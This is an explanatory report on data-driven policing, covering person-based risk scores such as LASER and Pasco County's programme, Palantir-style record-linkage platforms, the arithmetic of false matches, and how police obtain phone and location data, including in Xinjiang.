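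Los Angeles scored people by adding up points under LASER, a programme it started in 2011 to deal with violent repeat offenders. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2019) sets out the original rules. A person received five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having any past handgun arrest and having any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the last two years added one point. Staff told the inspectors that the term meant a recorded encounter connected with a gun incident, but no written rule defined it.

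A gang member on probation with one handgun arrest and four such contacts would therefore have 19 points. Someone with ten handgun arrests got the same five points for them as someone with one. In 2017 the department began awarding five points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the previous two years.

Each police area listed its 12 highest scorers. There was no minimum score, so someone listed in a quiet area could have scored too low to be listed in a violent one. According to Courthouse News, 44% of the people listed had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and nearly half had no gun arrests.

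Many areas did not follow the rules. Of the eight that inspectors visited, five took names from informal suggestions by officers, two ignored the points altogether and three included people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Two areas did nothing about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact them every day. Most people on the lists had few or no meetings with the police, often because officers couldn't find them. This suggests that not everyone listed faced constant harassment, but it also makes it hard to see what the lists achieved.

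Los Angeles suspended the lists in August 2018 and ended LASER in 2019. The department's spokesman said the data was "inconsistent," according to Government Technology.

From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ran an "intelligence-led policing" programme that used a basic algorithm to pick out "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. Deputies then visited their homes repeatedly. They looked for minor violations, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets, and fined people in the household who were not on any list. Robert Jones told FOX 13 News that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year, and arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times.

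A separate part of the programme labelled schoolchildren "at risk" if they got a single D grade in a semester, had three or four absences in a quarter, or had been the victim of certain crimes, according to programme documents reported by Techdirt. These may be reasonable grounds for a teacher or social worker to check on a child, but they are much weaker grounds for a visit from a deputy.

Four residents, represented by the public-interest law firm Institute for Justice, sued in 2021. According to Insurance Journal, the sheriff's office replied that this was not predictive policing, since it chose people by their criminal histories and aimed to serve the community. Using criminal histories does little to distinguish the office's approach from predictive policing, because scores in Chicago and Los Angeles also relied on police histories. The claim that it aimed to serve the community is hard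 to reconcile with the office's own documents. One deputy wrote in an email that the aim was to make the people on the list "move away or go to prison". A colleague, in his annual performance review, listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement.

The residents' lawyers selected and published the email and the review, but the sheriff made admissions of his own when he settled just before trial in December 2024. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, reports that the sheriff accepted that the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights: deputies had gone beyond what any member of the public may do at someone's front door, interfered with family relationships, and denied people due process. The sheriff's insurance fund paid $105,000, and he promised never to restart the programme. A federal court can enforce the settlement.

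In the Pasco programme, the harm came mainly from how police treated the people on the list, though the algorithm gave them a reason to keep going back. Better statistics would not have fixed this, because fining people's parents over the lawn would have been unjustified even if everyone on the list had been certain to offend again.

### London's Gangs Matrix and the homicide project

Keeping and sharing a score can harm people before any officer visits them. London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after riots the previous summer. Officers listed people they linked to gangs, scored them on records of violence and on intelligence, and graded them red, amber or green. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the force had not clearly distinguished victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs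 kept informal lists of people the force had already removed from the matrix, and police shared the data too freely with other organisations.

In 2022, facing a legal challenge from the campaign group Liberty, the force accepted that it had run the matrix unlawfully and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people in the lowest risk category. It retired the matrix in February 2024. The replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, still ranks individuals, but by the harm they are thought to cause rather than by gang membership.

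The British government has also studied whether it can predict murder. Statewatch used freedom of information requests to uncover the Ministry of Justice's Homicide Prediction Project and made it public in April 2025. By then the ministry had renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. The researchers used probation records and data from Greater Manchester Police. A data-sharing agreement listed markers of mental illness, addiction, self-harm and disability among the details that might help with prediction.

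Statewatch argued that the data included people with no convictions. The ministry denied this and said the project was purely research into whether it could better assess the risk of serious violence by people on probation. If so, the project did not give police a new list of suspects. It would still face an extreme base-rate problem, because England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year. Even among people with convictions, almost no one a model rated as high risk would go on to kill.

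Interest in scoring people has outlasted the older programmes. In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced a tool to predict violence by prisoners, using details such as their age and past involvement in violent incidents. The European Union, by contrast, has banned some predictions of individual offending.

### Scoring people in order to help them

The best case for person-based scores comes from Chicago, and it is a case for responding without the police. Heller and colleagues used the city's police records to predict who would be shot over an 18-month period. They included anyone with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months. Their model used 1,411 details about each person, including the arrests and injuries of people connected to them through past incidents. Like HunchLab, it used a long series of decision trees to make its forecast.

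The researchers tested the model on 327,181 people over a period that began in April 2018, using outcomes that had not been used to train it. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot, which is 106 times the rate for the city. The researchers estimated that a programme that halved this group's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because shootings are so costly to society.

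The model also predicted the average risk about correctly for Black, white and Hispanic people. Black men appeared in the data more often, but their predicted injuries matched their actual injuries. This is important evidence against the claim that police data must always exaggerate the danger in heavily policed groups. The result depends on predicting an outcome that hospitals and police record fairly consistently, so it would not carry over to a model that predicts arrests. A model can also get a group's average right and still rank individuals within the group incorrectly.

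As in the base-rate example, most of the people flagged (417 of the top 500) were not shot. The list contained only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. A third of all victims had no score because they had too little previous contact with the police. A list expanded to 4,244 people would have included 486 victims, or 11.5% of those listed.

Elaborate software was not essential either. A standard statistical method using only ten details found 419 victims with a list of the same length. A city could reasonably accept finding fewer victims in exchange for a score it could explain to the people on the list.

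Heller and colleagues argue against giving such predictions to the police. Their model predicts who is at risk of being shot, and nothing in the study shows that the same people are likely to shoot others. Most of those flagged will not be shot. Giving someone a place on a social programme they don't need wastes money and may carry some stigma, but an unnecessary police operation can deprive people of their liberty. The researchers also point out, however, that without the data, outreach workers can miss people they don't know and may favour those who are easiest to help.

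A related model helped choose men for READI Chicago, a programme that offered an 18-month subsidised job and cognitive behavioural therapy. Community organisations contacted the men, and nobody passed the predictions to the police. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) describes a randomised trial with almost 2,500 men, referred by the algorithm, by outreach workers or by prison and jail staff. The men were in real danger, as those in the comparison group suffered 11 shootings or homicides per 100 people over 20 months.

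Only 55% of the men offered a place in the programme ever attended. The programme made no significant difference on the trial's main measure, which combined injuries with arrests for serious violence. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but that finding was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their own shooting injuries and deaths by 43%, and both results held after the same adjustment. The largest improvements were among outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. Outreach workers seem to have known who would accept help, while the score identified which of those men were in the most danger. This pattern comes from one subgroup in a trial whose main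 result was null, so it needs to be replicated before cities rely on it.

READI is some evidence that the response matters more than the score. Chicago police had used a risk list to increase contact with people, and shootings among them did not fall, whereas at least some men in READI appear to have benefited from a job and therapy. But the two programmes used different models and reached different people. A fairer test would randomly assign people with the same scores to a police visit, an offer of services or neither.

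## How do police platforms join separate records and find patterns?

Los Angeles police compiled their files on LASER's targets with Gotham, a Palantir platform they adopted in 2011. Analysts used it to write "Chronic Offender Bulletins", which set out a person's criminal career, the places they went and the people they knew. The analysts drew on number-plate scans and the cards officers fill in after stopping someone, according to Egbert's *Platforms*, an overview of such software for criminologists. Calculating LASER's points took only simple addition. Data-integration platforms are built for the harder job of gathering everything else the police know about a person.

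### From separate files to a network

Suppose detectives are investigating a series of burglaries, and their force keeps crime reports, plate scans, stop records and phone records in four separate systems. The platform first imports the records or connects to those systems. It then has to reconcile their formats, since one system may store a full name in one field while another splits it into three.

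Next, the platform converts every record into a few common types, usually people, phones, cars, addresses and events. A crime report becomes an event at an address, with one person attached as the victim and perhaps another as a witness. A plate scan becomes an event that places a car on a street at a certain time. If the conversion drops the label "witness", the next analyst sees only a name attached to a burglary.

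The software then looks for entries that refer to the same thing, a process called record linkage. This is easy for phones and cars, which have unique numbers, but much harder for people.

Once the entries are linked, the platform can draw them as a network. Gotham's graph application shows people and objects as points joined by lines. In the burglary case, it might show that a car scanned near three of the houses belongs to a woman whose cousin often phones a convicted burglar. That is a useful lead, but it also puts the woman in a diagram of burglary suspects because she owns the car.

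The lines can mean very different things, such as "is married to", "phoned once" or "was in the same car when police stopped it", but they look similar on a screen. Egbert argues that drawing a connection already casts some suspicion on the people it joins.

Analysts can then search the network or set an alert, a search the software repeats whenever new records arrive. An alert on the woman's car would notify detectives the next time a camera records it. Newer systems can also use an AI model to summarise everything linked to a person. This saves hours of reading, but the summary can omit a detail that would have made a careful reader doubt a link.

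Analysts and software produce the result together, so it can be hard to reconstruct how they reached it. A detective may remember the name they ended up with but not which records were linked by guessing that a surname was misspelled.

### When two records seem to match

To decide whether two records belong to the same person, linkage software usually compares names, birth dates and addresses. For each field, it weighs how often two records of the same person match against how often records of different people match.

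In a hypothetical database of five million people with one entry each, an analyst searches for a man by surname and birth date. Two records of the same person agree on surname 95% of the time and on birth date 98% of the time. Typing errors and name changes cause the mismatches. Two different people share a surname 1% of the time and a birth date 0.003% of the time, or about one time in 33,000, because there are roughly 33,000 days in 90 years.

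- The man's own entry agrees on both fields with a probability of 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931.
- A stranger's entry agrees on both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.00003, or 0.0000003.
- Across five million entries, that makes an average of 1.5 strangers per search.

A thousand searches of this kind would find 931 right entries and about 1,500 wrong ones, so about 38% of the matches would be correct. The chance that two strangers' records agree is one in three million, but each search checks five million entries.

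The calculation assumes that the man is in the database, that his surname is very common, and that the two fields vary independently. The fields aren't independent if, for instance, clerks enter 1 January for unknown birthdays. With a surname that only one person in 10,000 has, 98% of the matches would be right. People with common names therefore get most of the wrong links.

The 38% applies to a match considered without the other search results. If the analyst knows the man is in the database and the search returns only one entry, that entry is right about 90% of the time, because a wrong entry can appear alone only when the software has missed the right one.

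Police often don't know whether the person they are looking up is in the database. If only ten of the thousand people were in it, the searches would return about nine correct entries and the same 1,500 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of matches would be correct, and a search that returned a single entry would be no more reliable.

Comparing an extra field makes matches more reliable. If town of birth also has to agree, and does so for 90% of true matches and 1% of strangers, the share of matches that are correct rises from 38% to 98%. But the software would then find only 84% of the people it should, because it would reject anyone whose birthplace was entered wrongly. A missed link can be serious too, if it hides a violent man's record from the officer dealing with his new partner.

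### What happened when Germany checked its air passengers

Very few air passengers are on a wanted list, so it is especially hard to find them without also flagging many other people. Germany requires airlines to send their booking data to a unit in the Federal Criminal Police Office. Software compares the bookings with German and European wanted lists, and staff check each match by hand. Between 29 August 2018 and 31 March 2019, the software found 94,098 matches, and staff confirmed 277 of them.

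AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer by a German campaign group, calls this an accuracy rate of 0.3%. The German interior ministry gave the figures to left-wing members of parliament on 17 April 2019, according to *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany* in eucrim, a European law journal. The article describes the 277 as cases in which officers took action. But the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019), the federal government's answers to further questions that May, defines them as matches that staff had confirmed and passed to the federal police, who still had to find the passenger.

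The government blamed the airlines' data and denied any weakness in the matching software. Most airlines did not collect birth dates or other details that would identify a passenger reliably. The worked example supports this explanation, because without the birth date, a search for the common surname would match about 50,000 strangers instead of 1.5. The German software also compared first names, which would reduce the number of false matches, but it still relied on details that many people shared.

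The government also objected to the phrase "false hits", calling them "technical hits" instead, and pointed out that the law requires the manual check. This is a reasonable defence of how passengers were treated, because staff threw out more than 93,000 bad matches before anyone had to answer questions at an airport. But it is a weak defence of the matching, which relied heavily on that manual check. A detective searching a police platform may not have time to do one.

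By 14 August 2019, the confirmed matches had led officers to find 514 wanted passengers at airports and arrest 57 of them, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*. In 381 cases, the notice was only a request to establish where the person was. The government argued that the system was especially useful on flights within the Schengen area, where there are normally no border checks to catch a wanted person.

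The 2025 figures look far better, but they cannot show whether name matching has improved, because they do not give a separate rate for people. The system flagged about 247,000 cases that year and staff confirmed 100,406, or 41%, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). In June 2019, Germany began checking passengers' documents against lists of wanted documents, using their number, type and nationality. The alerts that staff passed on in 2025 included 76,204 for listed objects, which are much easier to match than names.

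In 2025, officers met 12,819 passengers who proved to be the person named in a notice, and 1,556 of them were wanted for arrest. To find these 12,819 people, the system processed bookings for about 177 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once.

### Palantir's platforms in police hands

Police in Utah's Salt Lake Valley were among the first to use Palantir's software, from 2010. They combined mugshots, criminal records, airport data and reports of suspicious activity to investigate criminal networks. New Orleans began using the software in 2012 in a programme to reduce murders, which also drew on the locations of liquor stores, hospitals and parks. The city ended its relationship with Palantir in 2018 after the news site The Verge reported that their work included a secret predictive policing programme, a description Palantir disputed.

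European police forces have had mixed results with Gotham. Norway bought it in 2016 to connect 19 police databases in a project called Omnia, which cost nearly 100 million kroner (about $14 million) and failed. Europol, the EU's police agency, used Palantir software from 2016 to 2021. Several German states have adopted versions of the software, and the country's Constitutional Court restricted its use in 2023.

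Denmark's version, POL-INTEL, became fully operational in 2018. Danish police promoted it as a "super weapon" and a "quantum leap" in law enforcement. For *The Digital Leviathan*, Karlsson (2024) interviewed officers and followed the data of people police had profiled. He found that police rarely achieved the promised effects or fully adopted the new ways of working. Managers also used the platform to direct and limit what officers did, which caused conflict within the force.

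Omnia and POL-INTEL give reason to doubt both the sales pitch and the fear of total surveillance. A police force can own software that connects all its records and still do most of its work as before. The platform can still harm the people whose records it holds, since one analyst who uses it well can look up anyone.

Nectar, the Bedfordshire system, runs on Foundry, a more general Palantir product that the National Health Service also uses. In *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, Wilding and Milmo quote force documents they obtained, which describe "a single, unified view" of data from nine forces. These are probably the nine forces, from Kent to West Mercia, that share Athena, a records system that supplies data to Nectar. Officers seconded from other forces in the region may get access to parts of Nectar that suit their role.

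The documents describe profiles that combine crime records with other sources, such as financial information, and that cover suspects, victims, witnesses, children and people "about to commit a criminal offence". The quoted phrase shows that the force expects to hold profiles of people who have not yet committed the offence in question. It does not prove that Nectar forecasts anything, because it closely follows a category in British data protection law. Palantir denied that the police were using its software for predictive policing.

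In July 2025, Britain's regional organised crime units announced on their website, ROCU, a second Nectar pilot in the East Midlands. They said the platform would collate data that staff had previously gathered by hand, and would use AI to summarise and translate it. An assistant chief constable promised that a real person would always be "in the decision-making loop". The value of that safeguard depends on whether the person has a chance to check the summary against the underlying records, which is work the software is meant to spare staff.

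Palantir told Wilding and Milmo that within eight days of starting to use the software, Bedfordshire Police had found over 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation. The force says Nectar has also tripled the number of domestic violence disclosures, according to Computer Weekly. These are the best arguments for joining records, because signs of abuse may be scattered across several systems and mean little until someone sees them together. But neither figure shows how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many children the software flagged wrongly. The East Midlands pilot is due to compare the new methods with traditional ones, but police say its specific operational benefits will stay confidential.

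Colbert and Chowdhury found in *Palantir* (2026) that six British police forces have processed data with Palantir's software, at a cost of £7.8 million since 2023. One of them, London's Metropolitan Police, has used it to monitor its own staff rather than to investigate the public.

### Britain's plan to join records nationally

The planned National Data Integration and Exploitation Service would work on a much larger scale. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, is developing it with the Home Office. Its central "police data factory" would combine records from law enforcement agencies with records from the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. The council says these ministries will not be able to see the operational data or intelligence.

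Forces could then connect their own analytical tools to the shared data. These would probably include systems made by Palantir and the defence company BAE Systems, as well as Prometheus, which police built to compare the contents of seized phones with intelligence records. Police chiefs worried that buying many tools to analyse the same data would lead to "excessive costs" and "architectural incoherence", according to documents obtained by Computer Weekly. The same documents list Foundry as a preferred option for the service, although police had not announced a supplier.

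Some of the design work has begun. A BAE subsidiary received nearly £1.3 million for work that included designs for linking police data with other agencies' data, according to Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans*. A second contract, worth £2.3 million, runs until May 2027 and covers national police technology more broadly. The government and senior officers want the service to become part of the National Police Service, a new agency for England and Wales that will deal with terrorism and organised crime.

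Kate Fisher-Stevens, the official in charge, says that shared infrastructure will create "a single version of the truth". This is difficult to achieve by linking records, because larger databases produce more coincidental matches. If the database in the example held 50 million people instead of five million, each search would match an average of 15 strangers, and the share of correct matches would drop from 38% to about 6%. A national service would need more identifying details than a local one to be equally reliable.

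One solution is to give each person a unique number, which could prevent many of the errors that occur with names and birth dates. Design proposals have included links to the Single Unique Identifier, which the Department for Education is piloting to help agencies protect children. This identifier would also make it far easier to connect a child's school or care records with police files. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office whether the plan could give police data on all schoolchildren, but the Home Office did not answer. Better matching reduces the risk of mistaking one person for another, but it also makes it harder for people to keep different parts of their lives separate.

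### What changes when police can search everything at once

The sociologist Sarah Brayne did fieldwork inside the Los Angeles Police Department while it was using Gotham. In an older system, an officer might need several programs, some requiring formal permission, to look up someone's car, address and past stops. A platform can make all these records available from one screen. According to Egbert's summary of her work, Brayne found that this changed whom police looked up as well as how quickly they did it.

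She calls one result "net widening". Analysts increasingly checked people who had no police history of their own, such as witnesses and the friends and relatives of repeat offenders. People whom police already knew also came under closer watch, because analysts could add information from other institutions. Police can also reverse the usual order of an investigation by monitoring many people to find out whom to suspect, rather than looking closely at someone they already suspect.

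Brayne's research is good evidence of how officers in one large department worked, but it was not designed to measure how often these searches solved a crime or led police to the wrong person. Karlsson's findings in Denmark suggest that other forces may not change as much after buying similar software.

Following links between people's records can quickly bring many more people into a search. Suppose police start with the 12 people on a LASER list, and each person in the records has links to 30 others. There are up to 360 people one step from the list and up to 10,800 two steps from it. Overlapping friendships would reduce those numbers, but most of the people would still be included only because of whom they knew.

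Palantir replies that it does not allow customers to use its products for racial profiling, and that its customers already hold the data and decide how to use the software. Police similarly say that Nectar makes existing, legally accessible information easier to use.

As the reply says, a police force is responsible for choosing which databases to connect, who may search them and what to do with the results. But its control has limits in practice. When the New York Police Department switched from Palantir to other software in 2017, it could take its records with it, but it had to ask Palantir for its past analysis, including the connections its analysts had found, in a format the new system could read. Palantir repeatedly refused, citing its intellectual property, and Egbert notes that the outcome of the dispute is unknown.

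Even when police already hold the data, linking records lets them find people while searching in unrelated investigations. A woman who reports a burglary gives her name, address and phone number so that police can investigate it. While the report is only in a crime system, few people outside that investigation have reason to open it. Once a platform links it to other files, a detective on an unrelated drugs case can come across her by searching for a neighbour or a phone number.

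Her information is also being used for a new purpose, and it may be misread. An officer may record a rumour expecting colleagues to treat it with caution, but another officer who finds the note through a platform may not know the informant or the circumstances. If the two records belong to different people with the same name, the rumour is now attached to the wrong person.

These mistakes spread along the network. If 95% of links are right and errors are independent, a chain of two links is right about 90% of the time and a chain of three about 86%. If software wrongly merges two men's files, anyone who looks up either man will see the other's arrests, and an alert or an AI summary will repeat the error without showing its source. Correcting the original record does not help unless the platform also updates its copy and undoes the link.

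Joining records can also expose mistakes. An analyst who sees two birth dates or two addresses side by side may realise that the file describes two people, which nobody would notice if the records stayed apart. This depends on the platform showing where each detail came from and on someone having time to check.

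## How do police obtain and analyse mobile-phone data?

Phones provide some of the most detailed data in a police platform. A handset can hold years of messages and photographs, while mobile networks, technology companies and advertisers keep records of where it has been. Police can get this information in four ways, which reveal different things and collect data on very different numbers of people.

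| Route | What police get | Rough precision of location | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a seized phone | Messages, photos, browsing logs, saved locations and some deleted items | A few metres if an app saved a satellite fix | The owner and everyone who wrote to them |
| Network operator | Who called whom, when, and through which mast | Hundreds of metres in a city, several kilometres in the countryside | One customer, or every phone that used a mast |
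| Technology company | Account contents, searches and location history | A few metres to a few hundred | One account holder, or everyone in an area |
| Advertising trade | Times and places linked to an advertising ID | A few metres, or only a town if the position comes from an internet address | Anyone whose apps pass on their location |

### Copying a seized phone

To extract data from a phone, officers need physical access to it. They connect it to a device such as the UFED, made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, which exploits weaknesses in the operating system to get past the phone's security. Officers can sometimes copy everything within an hour, according to Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026). Statewatch counted more than 150 public contracts for Cellebrite's products in Europe since 2023, worth €69 million.

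In 2025 Greater Manchester Police arrested a woman over alleged direct action against Israel's war in Gaza and took her devices. Six months later they told her she would face no charges. Messages from her phone, including some that the Signal app had automatically deleted, then appeared in the prosecution's file on another activist, according to Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026). Kishtwari (2026), in *Revealed*, adds that the woman had exchanged the messages with that activist's co-defendant.

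Deleting a message from an app does not always erase it, because the phone can keep copies elsewhere, for instance in notification records. A message is also evidence about both people in the conversation, and detectives may have good reason to use it in a related case. But the woman's data stayed in use after police had dropped the case against her. People who write to a suspect have even less control over their data, because police can read their messages without seizing their phones.

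### Records from mobile networks

Mobile operators record which mast handled each call or data connection. Police can request one customer's history, or live "pings" that show roughly where a phone is now. In the case that led to the US Supreme Court's *Carpenter* ruling, investigators obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days of one man's movements.

Each such point shows only which mast the phone used and, usually, which side of the mast it was on. Hills, buildings and heavy network traffic can make a phone connect to a mast that is not the nearest one.

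A tower dump is a list of every phone that connected to a mast during a set period. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) notes that it can include the phones of many people who are not under investigation. Police can narrow the list by comparing dumps from several crime scenes.

Suppose a city has 500,000 phones, and two robberies happen near different masts, each with 5,000 phones using it at the time. If people moved around at random, each phone on the first mast's list would have a 1% chance of being on the second's, so about 50 phones would be on both by coincidence. With a list of the same size from a third robbery, the expected number of phones on all three by coincidence would fall to 0.5.

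A phone on all three lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because people do not move at random. A courier whose route passes all three masts could be on every list. The lists would also omit a robber who left his phone at home.

American operators have also sold location data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the communications regulator in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations without telling them, Techdirt reports.

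### Asking a technology company who was there

Police can ask a technology company for a suspect's emails, searches or location history. With a geofence warrant, they start from a place and time instead and require the company to identify the devices that were there.

Police in Virginia requested data from Google in three steps while investigating the 2019 credit union robbery behind the *Chatrie* ruling. They first asked about accounts within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery, and Google returned 19 without names. They then requested two hours of movements for nine of those accounts, and finally the identities of three account holders, one of whom later pleaded guilty.

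The method can work, but the search boundary was less exact than it looked on a map. Google expected a phone to be within the margin of error of its estimated position only about 68% of the time, so some people outside the search area could appear to be inside it. Google has since moved location histories from its servers to users' own phones, so it has much less to give police.

### Buying locations from the advertising trade

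Location data for sale comes from ordinary apps, including games, dating services and fitness trackers. Some apps contain a component that passes the phone's position to a data company. Others sell their advertising space by real-time bidding, in which an exchange sends details of the phone to many possible advertisers, who bid for the space just before an advert appears. The details can include the phone's location and its advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to it. Losing bidders receive the details too, so a company can collect locations without showing an advert.

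404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* cites an internal document showing that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought location data drawn from online advertising. According to Gizmodo, the document concerns a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2021. CBP wanted to find out whether data linked to advertising IDs could help it choose targets and vet people. EFF (2026), a US digital rights group, notes that CBP had never before acknowledged real-time bidding as one of its sources.

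The document does not show what CBP buys today, but other federal agencies have continued to buy such data. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to Webloc, which lets users search for phones that were in an area during a given period. In March 2026, the director of the FBI confirmed to the Senate that the bureau buys location data. Three years earlier, his predecessor had told Congress that the bureau was no longer actively buying it, SOFX reports.

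Webloc covers hundreds of millions of people, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. An advertising ID has no name attached, but that offers little protection, because if a phone is at the same house every night and the same office every weekday, an analyst can probably identify its owner in minutes.

Penlink, the Nebraska company that sells Webloc, says its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations. In a statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Penlink (2026) added that customers use its products to find kidnapped children and combat trafficking. But the consent is much weaker than it sounds, because someone who lets a game use their location is unlikely to expect immigration officers to search it. Even with clinics or churches removed, the data would still show people's movements between home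 and work.

The public knows little about how often police make such purchases. In September 2026, US intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

In an October 2026 notice, ICE said it intended to give Penlink a contract for a single system to search wiretaps, live pings, tower dumps and the contents of seized phones. Agents could set an alert for when a phone enters a marked area, and ask an AI assistant to translate or summarise the records. ICE did not say in the notice whether the system would also use Webloc's data, according to Wriston and Barragán.

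### The Bedfordshire cash-machine case

A British fraud case better shows what AI can do with seized phones. A Romanian gang operating out of Luton stole about £700,000 from cash machines at 51 locations between February and December 2024. Police made their first arrests that December, some of them at Luton Airport.

The suspects' phones, about two dozen in all, held 1.4 terabytes of data, much of it in Romanian. According to The Guardian's *Police AI chief admits crime-fighting tech will have bias* (2026), AI software translated 100,000 messages in a day, flagged about 120 possible offences and sorted the material into a package for detectives, who secured guilty pleas within weeks. Trevor Rodenhurst, Bedfordshire's chief constable, said his force could not have drawn evidence from so much data without the software.

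The saving in time is plausible, because a translator who spent one minute on each message would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Few forces would pay for that in a fraud case, so without the software detectives would probably have read only a small sample.

It is harder to tell how much the software contributed to the convictions. ROCU lists nine men who went to prison, three more than the Guardian does, and does not mention AI. It credits officers with tracking the gang's movements, linking more than 3,000 withdrawals and establishing how the gang's equipment worked. Police had also seized circuit boards programmed to manipulate the ATMs. According to Eurojust's *Action against ATM fraud in Romania and UK stopped* (2025), British and Romanian investigators worked as a joint team and Europol helped analyse the data.

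All nine men pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the translations. The 120 flags were leads for detectives to check, and the figure doesn't show how many were right or how many offences the software missed. The case is good evidence that AI can make a huge number of foreign-language messages searchable, but much weaker evidence that it interprets them reliably.

The UK government plans to pilot similar tools in up to ten forces during 2026–27 to help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence, according to its *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

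### Prometheus and Project Retrace

Prometheus, a tool built by police, checks a phone's contents against intelligence records after another tool has copied the phone. Officers use it mainly to investigate child sexual abuse, but police plan to extend it to a "far wider range" of offences and eventually offer it to every force.

Five forces already use Prometheus. The National Police Chiefs' Council will not name them or the organisations that helped develop the software. The official in charge told Computer Weekly that naming the forces would influence criminals' tactics and hamper work against child abuse. That is a reason to keep some operational details secret, but police could still publish how often the software's suggested links are wrong.

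Police describe Prometheus as "intelligence-only", and courts generally do not admit the output of such systems as evidence. A court needs material that both sides can examine, such as the original message and a record of how an officer copied it. A suggested link between a phone and an intelligence file is an inference rather than original material, and the file may contain an informant's tip that police want to keep confidential.

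Detectives can still act on the suggestion. If it leads them to a second phone with incriminating messages on it, they can present those messages in court and leave Prometheus out of the case. This protects defendants from being convicted on the software's output alone. It also means defence lawyers rarely get to test the software, and people it wrongly connects to a crime may never learn why police took an interest in them.

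Project Retrace, part of Bedfordshire's Nectar platform, uses extracted phone data to map where someone has been. Bedfordshire Police refused to explain how, and Computer Weekly could not establish whether the positions come from locations saved by apps, internet addresses or phone masts. The source matters because a location saved by an app might place someone in a particular shop, while an internet address might place them only in a particular town. A map that marks both with the same dot would mislead an officer who did not know the source.

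Nectar also has applications that translate phone data and recognise pictures of cocaine and cannabis. Amin (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that five East Midlands forces are ending their involvement with Nectar after the regional unit running their pilot decided not to take it forward.

Police copy phones belonging to victims and witnesses as well as suspects. A victim's phone may contain threats from an attacker, and a witness may have filmed the offence. In a rape case, investigators may want to read the messages between the complainant and the suspect. Copying the whole phone also captures medical appointments, intimate photographs and conversations with friends.

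An internal memo gave Nectar access to 11 types of specially protected information, including people's political opinions and sex lives, according to Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*. The force said it was not yet using Nectar for criminal investigations, only for limited tasks such as telling people about a partner's violent past.

### Xinjiang, where police searched phones to find suspects

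In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China home to the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, the authorities used phone data to screen the general population. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined this data with identity checks, vehicle records and officials' reports.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch worked with a German security firm to reverse-engineer a copy of the platform's mobile app. It found that the system flagged people for using a phone registered to someone else, leaving their home area without permission or using more electricity than normal, and that officers then investigated them. The app prompted officers to check phones for any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp, and to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number.

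People flagged by the platform could be detained. Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture for *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). The platform had flagged one woman for links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and reached her sister.

Police in the regional capital, Urumqi, also checked phones against a list of about 50,000 files they considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch found in *China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) that police had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. About 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860, contained a listed file. More than half of the matching files appeared to be ordinary religious material, including readings from the Quran.

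Bedfordshire's detectives searched the phones of people they had already arrested, whereas Xinjiang's authorities searched everyone's phones to decide whom to detain. The Xinjiang searches were unjust because the authorities treated a sister's call or a religious recording as a sign of danger. More accurate software would not have made the searches fair, since the woman in Aksu had in fact received the calls and the phones in Urumqi did contain the files.

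### How phone data mislead

Phone records identify a device or an account. Investigators have to work out who was using it, because people share, lend and sell their devices. In Xinjiang, the authorities treated a mismatch between a phone's registered owner and its user as suspicious in itself. A more careful investigator would look for other evidence that the owner had the phone, such as a camera image or a message only the owner could have written.

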